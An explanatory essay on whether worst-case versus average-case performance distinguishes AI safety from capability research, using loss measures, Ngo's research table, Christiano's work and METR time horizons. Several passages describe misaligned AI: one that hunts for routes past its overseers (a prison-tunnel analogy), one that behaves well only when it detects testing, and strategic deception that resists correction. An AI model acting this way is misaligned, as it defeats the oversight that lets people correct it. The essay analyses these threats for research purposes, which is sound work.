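# Worst-case and average-case performance as a line between AI safety and AI capability research

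## What do average-case and worst-case performance mean?

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) is usually classed as either capability research, which makes AI systems able to do more or to do it better, or safety research, which tries to stop them from doing harm. The classification matters because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?*, the boundaries of a field affect which projects get priority and whose advice policymakers hear. But much work seems to belong to both categories, since a system that makes fewer mistakes is often both more useful and less dangerous.

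The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo has proposed classifying research that prevents rare catastrophic failures as safety and research that raises typical performance as capability. The main objection is that a system that fails even occasionally cannot do high-stakes jobs, such as flying an aircraft, so performance in rare cases is itself a capability. Both the proposal and the objection rely on the terms average-case and worst-case performance, which statisticians and computer scientists define exactly.

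### From the mean to the worst case

The definitions start from a loss, a number L(x) that measures how badly a system does on an input x. A loss of 0 means that nothing went wrong. Each input also has a probability P(x) of turning up in use. Average-case performance is the mean loss, which adds up probability times loss over all inputs:

mean loss = E[L] = Σ P(x) · L(x)

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) notes that many of the successes of machine learning come from reducing the average loss on a sample of data. Accuracy is the most familiar form of this measure. If each failure has a loss of 1 and each success a loss of 0, the average loss is the error rate, which is one minus the accuracy.

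Worst-case performance needs a set of inputs S, and is the largest loss anywhere in that set:

worst loss over S = max L(x), for x in S

Worst-case performance ignores probabilities, so a very rare input counts as much as a common one if both belong to S. The result therefore depends on the choice of S. In their work on image classifiers, Robey and colleagues let S contain every version of a photograph in which each colour value differs from the original by at most 8 on a scale of 255. Without a limit of this kind, the problem tends to become hopeless. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, an essay on when to assume the worst, argues that worst-case assumptions usually make machine learning problems impossible to solve. A researcher can still treat one particular facet of the environment as worst-case, but has to choose which.

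Two other measures lie between the mean and the worst case. A quantile is the loss that the system exceeds on no more than a chosen fraction α of inputs:

quantile(α) = the smallest t for which P(L ≤ t) ≥ 1 − α

Engineers who run large websites report delays this way, for example as the waiting time that 99% of requests stay within. As *Environmental contours and optimal design* (2020) points out for engineering design, a quantile doesn't show how large the losses beyond it are. The 99% figure is the same whether the slowest 1% of requests take a minute or a week.

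Conditional value at risk (CVaR) repairs this. It is the mean loss in the worst fraction α of cases, and it comes from finance, where it also goes by the name of expected shortfall. A common shortcut takes the average of all losses at or above the quantile, but this goes wrong when many outcomes share the same loss, as they do when one simply counts failures. The general formula, which *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) sets out, is

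CVaR(α) = min over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / α }

The value of t that minimizes the formula is the quantile. The second term takes the amount by which losses exceed that quantile and divides it by α. When α = 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. As α approaches 0, the result approaches the largest loss that has any probability of happening. Average and worst case are the two ends of one scale, and an evaluator can choose any point on it.

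Engineers have a further shorthand for success rates close to 100%. If p is the probability of success, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, give the number of "nines of reliability" as

k = −log10(1 − p)

so that 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Each further nine means ten times fewer failures. The US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours comes to nine nines per hour of flight. The unit matters, because a long task made of many steps offers many chances to fail. So does the definition of success, as the following example shows.

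### Two models compared

Suppose two AI models answer the same stream of requests. Model A fails harmlessly on 1% of them, with a loss of 1 each time, and catastrophically on 1 in 100,000, with a loss of 100,000 each time. Model B fails harmlessly on 3% and catastrophically on 1 in 10 million, with the same losses per failure.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | about 99% | about 97% | A |
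| Nines, counting every failure | 2.0 | 1.5 | A |
| Nines, counting catastrophes only | 5 | 7 | B |
| Mean cost per request | 1.01 | 0.04 | B |
| Quantile, worst 0.01% | 1 | 1 | neither |
| CVaR, worst 0.01% | 10,001 | 101 | B |
| Worst cost of all | 100,000 | 100,000 | neither |

The mean cost of A is 0.01 × 1 + 0.00001 × 100,000, or 1.01, and almost all of it comes from an event that most users will never see. The mean cost of B is 0.03 + 0.01, or 0.04. The CVaR figures can be checked by counting requests. Out of 100,000 requests to A, the worst 0.01% are one catastrophe and nine harmless failures, with an average cost of about 10,001. Out of 10 million requests to B, the worst 0.01% are one catastrophe and 999 harmless failures, with an average cost of about 101. The shortcut formula would have averaged over all of each model's failures and given about 101 for A and 1.3 for B, both far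 too low.

Accuracy and mean loss are both averages over the same requests, but they rank the models in opposite orders because they weight failures differently. Accuracy counts every failure equally, while mean loss assigns a catastrophe a loss of 100,000. If that figure were below about 2,020, A would have the lower mean loss as well as the higher accuracy. An average therefore already accounts for the tail, the rare and bad end of the distribution, when the loss reflects how severe each harm is. A line between research on average performance and research on the worst case depends on what one averages as well as on whether one averages.

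The strict worst case doesn't help us choose between A and B, since both can do damage of 100,000. Oddly, it would also rank a third model that refuses every request above both of them. If each refusal counts as damage of 1, that model's worst-case damage would be only 1, and even its mean damage, 1.00, would be slightly below A's.

Averages neglect the tail in practice, even though nothing in the formula requires it. One reason is sampling. If a tester runs 10,000 requests through A, the chance of seeing no catastrophe is about 90%. The tester would then estimate the mean cost at about 0.01 for A and about 0.03 for B, and pick the wrong model. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* extends this point to training, where developers typically maximise average-case performance, which can fail to control the probability of tail events. If catastrophic inputs are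 rare enough, even billions of samples may not contain one.

The other reason is that someone has to decide how much each harm counts. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm can be informative. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which examines the safety case for a particle collider, calculates that a 2 in 100 million chance of killing 6 billion people amounts to 120 expected deaths. The probability alone, which is about the yearly risk that a shark kills a given American, sounds negligible, but an experiment certain to kill 120 people would never have received permission.

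The scale used to weight failures can also have too narrow a range. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, partly on how often and how badly they break rules such as a ban on destructive operations. Its weights run from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one. If every failure in the example counted as a violation, A would score 0.9975 and B 0.9925, and A would look safer because a catastrophe would count only four times as much as a slip. The paper keeps the safety score out of its overall reliability average so that an agent's other scores can't mask catastrophic harm 1% of the time when it behaves well the other 99%.

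For harms without a monetary value, *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, estimates the probability that the harm reaches a stated level rather than turning it into a number and averaging. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat the harm from existential risks, those that could permanently curtail humanity's potential, as unlimited. A and B would then both have infinite mean harm, even though B is a hundred times less likely to cause the disaster, but A and B would still differ in their number of nines. Hendrycks and Mazeika calculate that if catastrophes strike at random at a steady rate, one more nine makes a civilisation last ten times longer on average.

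In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), defined a catastrophe as an event that one is not willing to let happen even once. He described a system by two separate numbers, the probability of catastrophe and the reward the system earns if none occurs. This avoids having to decide how much extra reward would make up for a higher risk of catastrophe. But if one system does better on one number and worse on the other, no formula determines which is better overall.

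Christiano also describes when good average-case performance is enough. In *Low stakes alignment* he calls a situation low-stakes if a small number of decisions can't matter much, so that people can notice bad behaviour and retrain the system before anything irreversible happens. Let ρ be the most harm a single decision can do, k the delay before the system can learn from it, and T the number of decisions. He aims for a total shortfall, compared with a well-aligned system, on the order of ρk√T. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the shortfall per decision shrinks as T grows. The guarantee is useful only if ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. It is not useful when a single decision could cause a catastrophe, because ρ is then huge.

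### Rare, severe and sought-out failures

When people talk about the worst case, they may mean a failure that is rare, one that is severe, or one that somebody is looking for. These properties often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

How rare a failure is and how severe it is are separate questions. *Risk Quantization by Magnitude and Propensity* (2021) compares a loss of 1,000 that has a probability of 0.1 with a loss of 200 that has a probability of 0.5. The mean loss is 100 in both cases, but the difference would matter a great deal to someone who could survive a loss of 200 but not one of 1,000. For this reason Paté-Cornell, in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, describes a risk by the whole probability distribution of its outcomes. A rare failure may be trivial, like a formatting error that shows up only in leap years, and a severe one can be common if a badly built agent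 keeps deleting files. Rabanser and colleagues observe that accuracy does not distinguish a formatting error from a deleted file.

Severity also depends on factors outside the model. *R-BED* treats the probability that a failure does any harm as a separate factor, and deployment controls can lower it. The same mistaken command destroys a company's records if the agent has write access and no backup exists, but takes ten minutes to undo if there is a backup. Adding the backup reduces the harm in the tail without making the model fail less often.

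An adversary can also make a rare failure common. Model B fails catastrophically on 1 request in 10 million only while requests arrive in their usual proportions. If the failure depends on a request's wording, a person who finds that wording can send it every time. Robey and colleagues measured a similar gap in an image classifier trained to withstand most small changes to a picture. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the classifier was right 93.8% of the time when the changes were random. When an algorithm searched for the most damaging change of the same maximum size, accuracy fell to 0.7%, because almost every picture had some change that caused an error, even though random changes rarely did. A classifier trained specifically against such searches reached 47%, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures was about 84%, compared with 94% for the other model.

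*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* warns against carrying conclusions from one of these situations to another. If an AI system is looking for a way past its overseers, blocking most routes achieves little, because the system will take one that remains. But the training process that produced the system is not aimed at producing a dangerous model, so what matters is how common dangerous models are among those it might produce, not just whether any exist.

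The earlier formulas can also cover adversaries. The Alignment Research Center suggests treating a red team, a group that tries to provoke failures, as a source of inputs with its own probabilities, and asking how likely it is to trigger a catastrophe. The loss stays the same and only P(x) changes, but the average over attackers can differ greatly from the average over ordinary users.

Writers disagree on whether protection against attackers is part of AI safety. Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of their study and use "safety" narrowly, to mean limits on the harm an agent does when it fails. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) likewise defines safety in terms of environments without an adversary, so attacks fall under security instead. Anyone who equates safety research with worst-case research has to say whether that includes protection against attackers.

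### Systems and research

The words "safe" and "capable" can describe either an AI system or a piece of research, and much confusion comes from mixing up the two uses. Even when applied to systems, "capability" has more than one meaning. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define a system's capabilities, in terms they call crude, as its performance ceiling on more general cognitive tasks. By that standard, A and B may be equally capable, if both can answer the same hardest question at their best. Hendrycks and Mazeika connect "general capabilities" with accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems, which would put A ahead. Neither description accounts for B's greater reliability in avoiding catastrophe.

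The dispute over Ngo's proposal is about how to classify research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini classify a project by its aim. They count it as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, whether these are catastrophic or as everyday as a breach of privacy. Ngo proposes classifying work by the kind of failure it reduces.

Judging research is different from judging a system. Suppose two teams improve Model A. The first cuts its catastrophes from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million and changes nothing else. Accuracy rises by about a thousandth of a percentage point, too little for any ordinary test to detect, and the mean loss falls from 1.01 to 0.02. The second team halves the harmless failures. Accuracy rises by half a point, and the mean loss barely moves, from 1.01 to 1.005. By the proposed test, the first team did safety research and the second did capability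 research, although both improved the same system. A third team might teach A to check its reasoning and cut both kinds of failure at once, and the test as stated doesn't put that team's work in a single category.

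## Why would worst-case work count as safety research?

Ngo set out his proposal in *Defining alignment research* (Ngo, 2024). The essay covers alignment research, a narrower subject than AI safety, and focuses on which work could help prevent an existential catastrophe from misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Ngo thinks "alignment" and "capabilities" are useful words for describing AI systems. Researchers now commonly assume that a model's performance on many tasks will improve roughly in parallel, so it makes sense to speak of a model's general capability. He is much less happy with the two words as labels for research.

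### Three reasons not to go by effects

Ngo gives three reasons not to classify research as alignment or capability work by whether people can use it to make AIs more aligned or more capable.

The effects of research are hard to foresee. Darwin's study of barnacles and finches led him to principles that govern all life, and Ngo expects big advances in understanding neural networks to be useful in many ways too. Several lines of alignment research have already made AI more capable, or plausibly will. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made language models more obedient but also better at carrying out tasks coherently. Scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people check work they can't easily check alone, can catch misbehaviour, but it can also clean up training data. One paper that Ngo quotes found that AI critics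 could spot hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies alignment, kept its theoretical work on "agent foundations" secret because it thought the work might advance capabilities.

Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Those who think alignment is very hard tend to regard most existing research as useless or harmful, as MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky does. Christiano, by contrast, has defended research on RLHF and language model agents.

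Ngo's third reason is that most machine learning research improves performance in some narrow domain and is unlikely to generalise far. He calls this applications research and thinks it should count as neither alignment nor capability work. He thinks published comparisons of how many people work on alignment and on capabilities are misleading because they ignore how common applications research is.

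The first two reasons count against any test based on a project's eventual results. That includes the proposal read literally, which counts work as safety research if it turns out to reduce rare catastrophic failures. If a team teaches a model to check its reasoning, nobody may know which failures this reduces until people have used the model for a long time. Ngo's criteria avoid this difficulty because they concern what the research focuses on, which a reader can often judge from a project's plan without forecasting its consequences or knowing why the researchers took it up.

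### Two criteria and a table

Ngo's first criterion is a focus on the worst case. Ngo writes that most machine learning research tries to improve average performance, on a few tasks or many. Alignment researchers mainly want to prevent a model's worst misbehaviour, which may be very rare and may occur mostly when the model expects not to be caught. Ngo accepts that the two kinds of work sometimes overlap, but expects them to generally look fairly different.

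Ngo's second criterion is a scientific approach, which aims to understand how things work rather than just make them work, as engineering does. He thinks people don't yet understand much about how neural networks function. But he finds "understanding deep learning" too broad a criterion, because research on optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network during training, would mostly lead to better optimizers. So he narrows it to research on a model's cognition rather than its behaviour.

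Ngo takes this contrast from psychology. Behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner held that scientists could study only patterns of behaviour, since nobody could observe mental states. Noam Chomsky objected that stimulus and response couldn't explain how people handle a vast range of sentences they have never met. Ngo thinks machine learning is now roughly where psychology was in the 1950s. A researcher can list the kinds of behaviour that occur on a narrow task. But when a model behaves consistently across many tasks, its next action is harder to predict without some account of what goes on inside it. This also matters for the worst case, because a tester who has seen only good behaviour can't infer the motives behind it.

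Ngo combines the criteria in a table, with what he considers a central example in each cell:

| | Average-case | Pessimistic-case | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| Science of behaviour | Science of optimization | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Science of cognition | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

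Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power. AI control is the study of safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get around them. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a network. In concept-based interpretability, researchers look for ideas that people would recognise, while in mechanistic interpretability they try to work out the computation itself. Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals. Ngo describes the pessimistic case only as a step between the average and worst cases.

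Ngo places adversarial robustness, the effort to make models withstand inputs designed to break them, in the worst-case column and the engineering row. He acknowledges a good deal of rigorous science on such inputs, but chooses engineering because the best defences so far seem to him "fairly hacky and unprincipled". He also says the exact placement of any field is subjective.

Ngo then defines alignment research as work near the bottom-right corner and capability research as work near the top-left, with a spectrum in between. Worst-case focus is only half of this test. Suppose we give a field one point for each step to the right and one for each step down (he assigns no scores himself). Scaling gets 0 and agent foundations gets 4. Adversarial robustness gets 2, the same as concept-based interpretability, which is in the average-case column. A field can therefore focus entirely on worst-case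 performance and still land in the middle. The short version of the proposal, which contrasts rare failures with typical performance, leaves out the table's rows.

In the essay's last sentence, Ngo writes more loosely that promoting alignment means advancing "worst-case and/or cognitivist AI research". With "or", adversarial robustness qualifies, but so does concept-based interpretability, so a worst-case focus is no longer necessary. The corner that defines alignment research also contains agent foundations, which MIRI feared might advance capabilities. Placing a project in that corner therefore classifies the work but doesn't guarantee that its results will be harmless.

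### What the security analogy supports

Ngo supports the first criterion with an analogy to computer security. In an ideal world, he says, most software engineering would count as security work, because engineers would build security in from the start. In practice, building secure systems takes different skills from ordinary programming, and it rarely happens unless security is some team's main priority.

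He credits Yudkowsky's writing on "security mindset". In MIRI's fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a philanthropist tells a security professional that she doubts security needs to be a separate topic in computer science. People raise the same doubt about AI. According to *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, an essay on building AI that withstands adversaries, the computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to point out that "building bridges that stay up" is not a separate field from building bridges.

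Ngo's version of the analogy supports much of Amber and Russell's position. If security could in principle be part of ordinary engineering, then the two are separate because of how people train and what their employers reward. That difference in emphasis may be a good reason to fund specialists, but it doesn't show that they study a different problem.

*Useful Does Not Mean Secure* makes the stronger claim that AI differs in kind from other fields of science and engineering. An AI system with the wrong goals might act like a bridge that looks for its own weak points, hides them from the engineers and waits for a chance to bring down every other bridge. The essay gives the example of a prison that sends inmates to work in its offices. If the guards start watching office block 17, they can reward good work there and punish plotting, but the inmates who had planned a tunnel from block 17 dig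 it from block 18 instead. The prison's average performance improves because more useful work gets done, but the prison is no harder to escape from.

This argument holds only if something is working against the overseers. A reply to the essay points out that developers might avoid creating a powerful adversary, for example by using each generation of well-aligned systems to help design the next. They would still need very low failure rates, since a chance failure could produce an adversary that is hard to correct, but until that happened they would be dealing with accidents. The essay also describes an optimistic view that useful AI can't be built without solving the security problem, so the field will solve it in the normal course of work. Someone who holds that view can still agree that adversaries make the problem different in kind, but would deny that it needs a field of its own.

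Ngo also expects that, in practice, pressure will lead developers to give up worst-case performance for average-case performance, even if highly principled capability research would in theory help with alignment. The image classifiers in the previous section show that such a trade-off can exist, where the one that resisted deliberate attacks was about ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR.AI, adds that safety researchers had often assumed adversarial robustness would improve as capabilities grew. Attacks on superhuman game-playing systems made that less certain, and raised the possibility that worst-case robustness will keep lagging behind average-case capabilities. These arguments support a difference in emphasis between safety and capability research, because worst-case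 performance may improve more slowly and somebody needs to work on it if developers neglect it. If customers punished rare failures heavily enough, developers would be under pressure to favor worst-case performance instead.

The last argument is that rare misbehaviour is hard to study. Red-teaming reveals some examples but misses any that the attackers can't find. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system can't behave in a certain way, would need a precise statement of the bad behaviour and, Ngo thinks, significant research breakthroughs. He leaves open whether methods that work on today's models will help with more capable ones.

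How much this argument supports depends on why the failure is rare. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, a tester needs about 3/p random requests, where p is how often the failure occurs. A failure that happens 1 time in 100 takes about 300 requests, and one that happens 1 time in 10 million takes about 30 million. The second test is much larger, but the procedure is the same, and no particular frequency separates one kind of research from another. If, however, a model can tell a test from real use and misbehaves only when it predicts that no one will notice, p is zero in every test, and no number of requests is enough. Ngo mentions this possibility only in a parenthesis, but it is a stronger reason than rarity to treat worst-case work as a different kind of research.

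### Typical tasks and tail risks

Two years before Ngo's essay, Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a similar division of labour. They link general capabilities to "typical" tasks, and want capability researchers to concentrate on the potential benefits of AI and safety researchers on minimising potential tail risks. They too compare the arrangement to software, where security engineers work with other engineers.

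Hendrycks and Mazeika add the word "typical" because of the no free lunch theorem, which is roughly that no learning method beats any other on average over all mathematically definable tasks. The word excludes arbitrary tasks that nobody faces, but it doesn't clearly exclude rare events within ordinary tasks. A self-driving car's skill on an icy road could still be part of its general capabilities. Only the advice to minimise tail risks puts rare cases on the safety side.

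They also warn against framing the issue as safety versus capabilities, since greater intelligence can help or harm safety. An agent with a better model of the world may cause fewer unintended consequences, and one that plans further ahead may take fewer irreversible actions. Ordinary capability research can therefore make worst-case failures less likely. So they want safety research to improve safety more than general progress would have anyway, and they suggest tracking the balance between safety and capabilities as a kind of ratio.

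Hendrycks and Mazeika divide safety research into four parts: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Robustness includes withstanding adversaries and unusual situations, so they count adversarial robustness entirely as safety research, whereas it is halfway along Ngo's spectrum. Part of the disagreement is only about words, because Ngo is defining alignment research, which Hendrycks and Mazeika treat as one part of safety. But they also have no requirement like Ngo's second criterion, so they would accept an unprincipled fix that reliably reduced a serious risk.

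Hendrycks and Mazeika do see one qualitative difference. In many settings, people can accept the remaining risk once a system is reliable enough. Existential risks have no such level of reliability, because a single failure is permanent. This difference between harms doesn't carry over neatly to research. The same technique for detecting unusual inputs might protect a spam filter or a weapons system, and only for the weapons system would each further nine of reliability keep its full value. They also give tail risks special attention because researchers tend to neglect problems that mostly involve rare but highly consequential events. Much like Ngo's point about pressure, this reason concerns which work to prioritize.

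### Christiano on catastrophes

The argument that catastrophes call for a different kind of learning, not just more care, goes back at least to *Learning with catastrophes*, the 2016 post in which Christiano defined the term. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Machine learning normally improves a system by correcting the mistakes it makes, which doesn't work for a mistake that must never happen. Christiano says a system typically has no reliable way to avoid such mistakes without strong statistical assumptions.

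He therefore changes the information that the system learns from. An agent goes through a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. An oracle, such as a human quality analyst, can judge whether any transcript is catastrophic, even if the events in it never took place, so training can begin with invented catastrophes before the agent has done anything in the world. There is no time to consult the oracle during a real episode, and a single catastrophic transcript means that the whole effort has failed. The aim is to earn as much reward as the best policy in a given class that never makes a catastrophic decision.

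Worst-case work differs in kind from average-case work most clearly in the feedback it needs. An agent trained on rewards from real episodes learns to do well in the situations it meets, but it may learn nothing about a disaster that hasn't yet occurred, however many safe episodes it completes. To learn to avoid such a disaster, it needs judgements about imagined cases, and someone has to find the cases worth judging. Christiano shows that if one could search every possible environment for catastrophes and train on each one found, the process would converge, but the search takes exponential time.

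The model also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe no matter what the environment does. A commenter on the post calls this a strong assumption. If the environment can do anything a computer could simulate, and the oracle looks only at outcomes, then some environment will produce a catastrophe whatever the agent does. So either the environment must have limits or the oracle must also judge the agent's decisions. Christiano leans towards the second option, since he wants the oracle to mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision on plausible observations.

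A reviewer of Ngo's essay reaches a similar conclusion but suggests renaming the table's columns "fragile" and "robust". The reviewer finds it unclear what distribution "average-case" averages over, and notes that rare failures can have systematic causes rather than being bad luck. Fragile methods work when people can fail, repair the system and try again, while robust methods are for situations in which even one failure would be unacceptable. The reviewer adds that fragile methods are often enough to advance capabilities but are unlikely to be enough for alignment. On this version, the line depends on whether people can try again after a failure, so a failure could call for robust methods without being especially rare.

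Christiano includes average-case problems in alignment. *Low stakes alignment* splits the alignment problem roughly into two parts, low stakes and the handling of catastrophes, and he starts with the first because he knows how to define it. In the low-stakes part, where average-case performance is enough, he expects the main difficulty to be finding a good objective to train on. He thinks that even in a world where every big change took thousands of small steps, AI systems could make things steadily worse if people didn't understand what each step was doing. That would be an alignment failure in ordinary cases, and research on it would count as capability work under a test based only on rare failures.

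Christiano also uses "worst case" in another sense. In *My research methodology* (2021), he calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Whether most ways of preventing this would work depends on what neural networks learn and how they generalise. He wants methods that would work whatever the answers are, so that nobody can tell a plausible story in which the method leads to egregious misalignment. His worst case ranges over possible facts about machine learning, whereas Ngo's columns concern the behaviour of a given model. A researcher can combine the two, for instance by looking for an objective that gives good average behaviour under every plausible account of how networks learn.

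*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* explains that cryptographers plan for the worst case by assuming that an eavesdropper reads every message. The assumption is usually false, but a method that survives it also works in easier conditions, while a method tested only in easier conditions may not survive it. Worst-case thinking is used here to test ideas, and it can be applied to research in any column of Ngo's table.

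More recent work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano worked, approaches rare failures differently. It aims to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The estimator has to be robust against adversaries, since training might otherwise lower the estimate without lowering the risk. If the plan succeeds, it would give developers a low probability of catastrophe, which is an average over cases, rather than a guarantee for every input.

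## Why might reliability in high-stakes tasks count as capability?

A self-driving car that completes 99% of its trips and crashes on the rest can't work as a taxi. Engineers who eliminate the crashes prevent rare, severe failures, which makes their work safety research under the short version of Ngo's proposal. They also make the car able to do the job, which looks like an increase in capability.

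### The argument in steps

The objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system can do some jobs only if its success rate is above a threshold.
2. Being able to do a job is a capability.
3. So work that takes a system past the threshold increases its capability, even if the work removes only rare failures.

The argument has no standard statement, and several writers whose views support it accept only part of it. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, for example, predicts in *It's time to be right* (2026) that defects will limit the use of AI agents more than capabilities will. He says that almost nobody wants an agent that often makes serious mistakes, but that one that often makes trivial mistakes is still good enough to summarise an email about a soccer league. An agent that makes rare but serious mistakes is useful mainly to experts who can review and debug its work.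 Brooker accepts that some jobs have a threshold, but he treats the defect rate as separate from capability, so his view does not support the second premise.

A threshold can also concern ordinary performance rather than rare failures. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. A model might miss such a standard because its ordinary work is mediocre, for instance if it always uses its first idea, and fixing that would be capability research by anyone's definition. The objection depends on cases like the taxi, where typical performance is already good and only rare failures keep the system from being used for the job.

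Whether reliability counts as capability depends on what it means to be able to do a job. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measures ability by how long a task a system can complete at a stated success rate, so a more reliable system scores higher. Harding and Kirk-Giannini instead define capability as a performance ceiling. By that definition, a car that has driven across a city once without crashing has already shown its ceiling, however often it crashes on other trips. Ordinary usage is closer to Kwa and colleagues' measure. Few patients would say that a surgeon can do an operation if the surgeon completes it only one time in ten.

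On this reading, Model B from the first section is more capable than Model A, despite its lower accuracy. For example, an employer who tolerates minor errors on 5% of requests but no more than one catastrophe in a million could use Model B but not Model A.

Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that removing the crashes can be both safety and capability research. That is a problem only for a test that puts each project in a single category. It is less of a problem for Ngo's fuller version, since he classifies research by its focus rather than its effects and accepts some overlap. He could say that the taxi engineers focus on the worst case and also happen to make the car more capable. But the test would then be no use for identifying research that leaves capabilities unchanged.

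### How small error rates add up

The simplest argument for counting reliability as capability comes from long tasks. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one failed step ruins the task, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
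| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Raising a system's success rate per step from 99% to 99.9%, or adding any further nine, lets it attempt a job about ten times as long with the same chance of success. The chance of finishing falls to one half after about 69 steps at 99% and about 693 steps at 99.9%.

The table also shows an ambiguity in the proposal, which doesn't specify the unit for deciding whether a failure is rare. A team that raises the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% is working on rare failures if the unit is a step, since only one step in a hundred failed to begin with. But the same work raises the success rate on 100-step jobs from 37% to 90%, which is a clear improvement in average performance.

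Real tasks depart from the formula partly because an agent may notice a mistake and repair it. If each step goes wrong 1% of the time but the agent repairs nine errors out of ten, a 100-step job succeeds about 90% of the time, the same as if the agent had made a tenth as many errors. Brooker points out that agents are feedback loops and can work around gaps in the underlying model. Better recovery comes from the general skill of checking and reconsidering one's work, so it supports the objection.

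Failures may also cluster in certain jobs. Suppose an agent fails every step of one job in a hundred and never errs on the others. Its success rate is 99% per step and also 99% per job, however long the jobs are. Multiplying the step rates would badly underestimate its success rate per job. Whether real agents' failures cluster is partly an empirical question, and the best-known data on it come from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do.

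### Time horizons and half-lives

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed at a given rate. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs to complete the task. METR runs each agent six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks, fits a curve relating success to human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

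The 50% horizon has grown quickly, from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) to about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the latter. The interval is wide because the newest models solve nearly every task in the test. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled METR's next update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

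Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at an 80% success rate was only 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons were four to six times shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%, and concluded that even models that sometimes succeed at difficult tasks can't reliably do tasks of moderate length.

The philosopher Toby Ord offered a simple explanation. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, borrows the constant hazard rate from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. For each minute of work that a task would take a human, the agent has the same chance of failing, no matter how far it has come. Success then declines with task length t the way a radioactive substance decays:

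success rate = 2^(−t / T50)

where T50 is the 50% horizon, which acts as the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = T50 × log2(1/p)

Under this formula, the hazard rate determines every horizon, so halving it doubles the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon and all the others. Research that makes an agent more dependable on short tasks would have the same effect as research that lets it attempt longer ones, leaving no basis for a line between them. If Ord's formula held exactly, it would be the best evidence for the objection.

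The fit is only approximate. The formula puts the 80% horizon at 0.32 times the 50% horizon, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio was about 0.25. Ord thought noise could explain the difference, and he preferred the constant hazard model partly because it has one free parameter, while METR's curve has two. Newer models haven't moved closer to 0.32. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted METR's kind of curve to METR's current data. For nine of the ten models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, the slopes imply an 80% horizon at most a quarter as long as the 50% horizon.

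The gap grows at higher success rates. METR's curve gives

horizon at p = T50 × ((1 − p) / p)^(1/β)

where β is the slope. A slope of 1 makes the 80% horizon exactly a quarter of the 50% one, and a slope of about 0.8 makes it between a fifth and a sixth. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the results are:

| Success rate | Constant hazard | METR's curve, slope 1 | METR's curve, slope 0.8 |
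|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 2.5 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 91 minutes | 67 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 36 seconds | 6 seconds |

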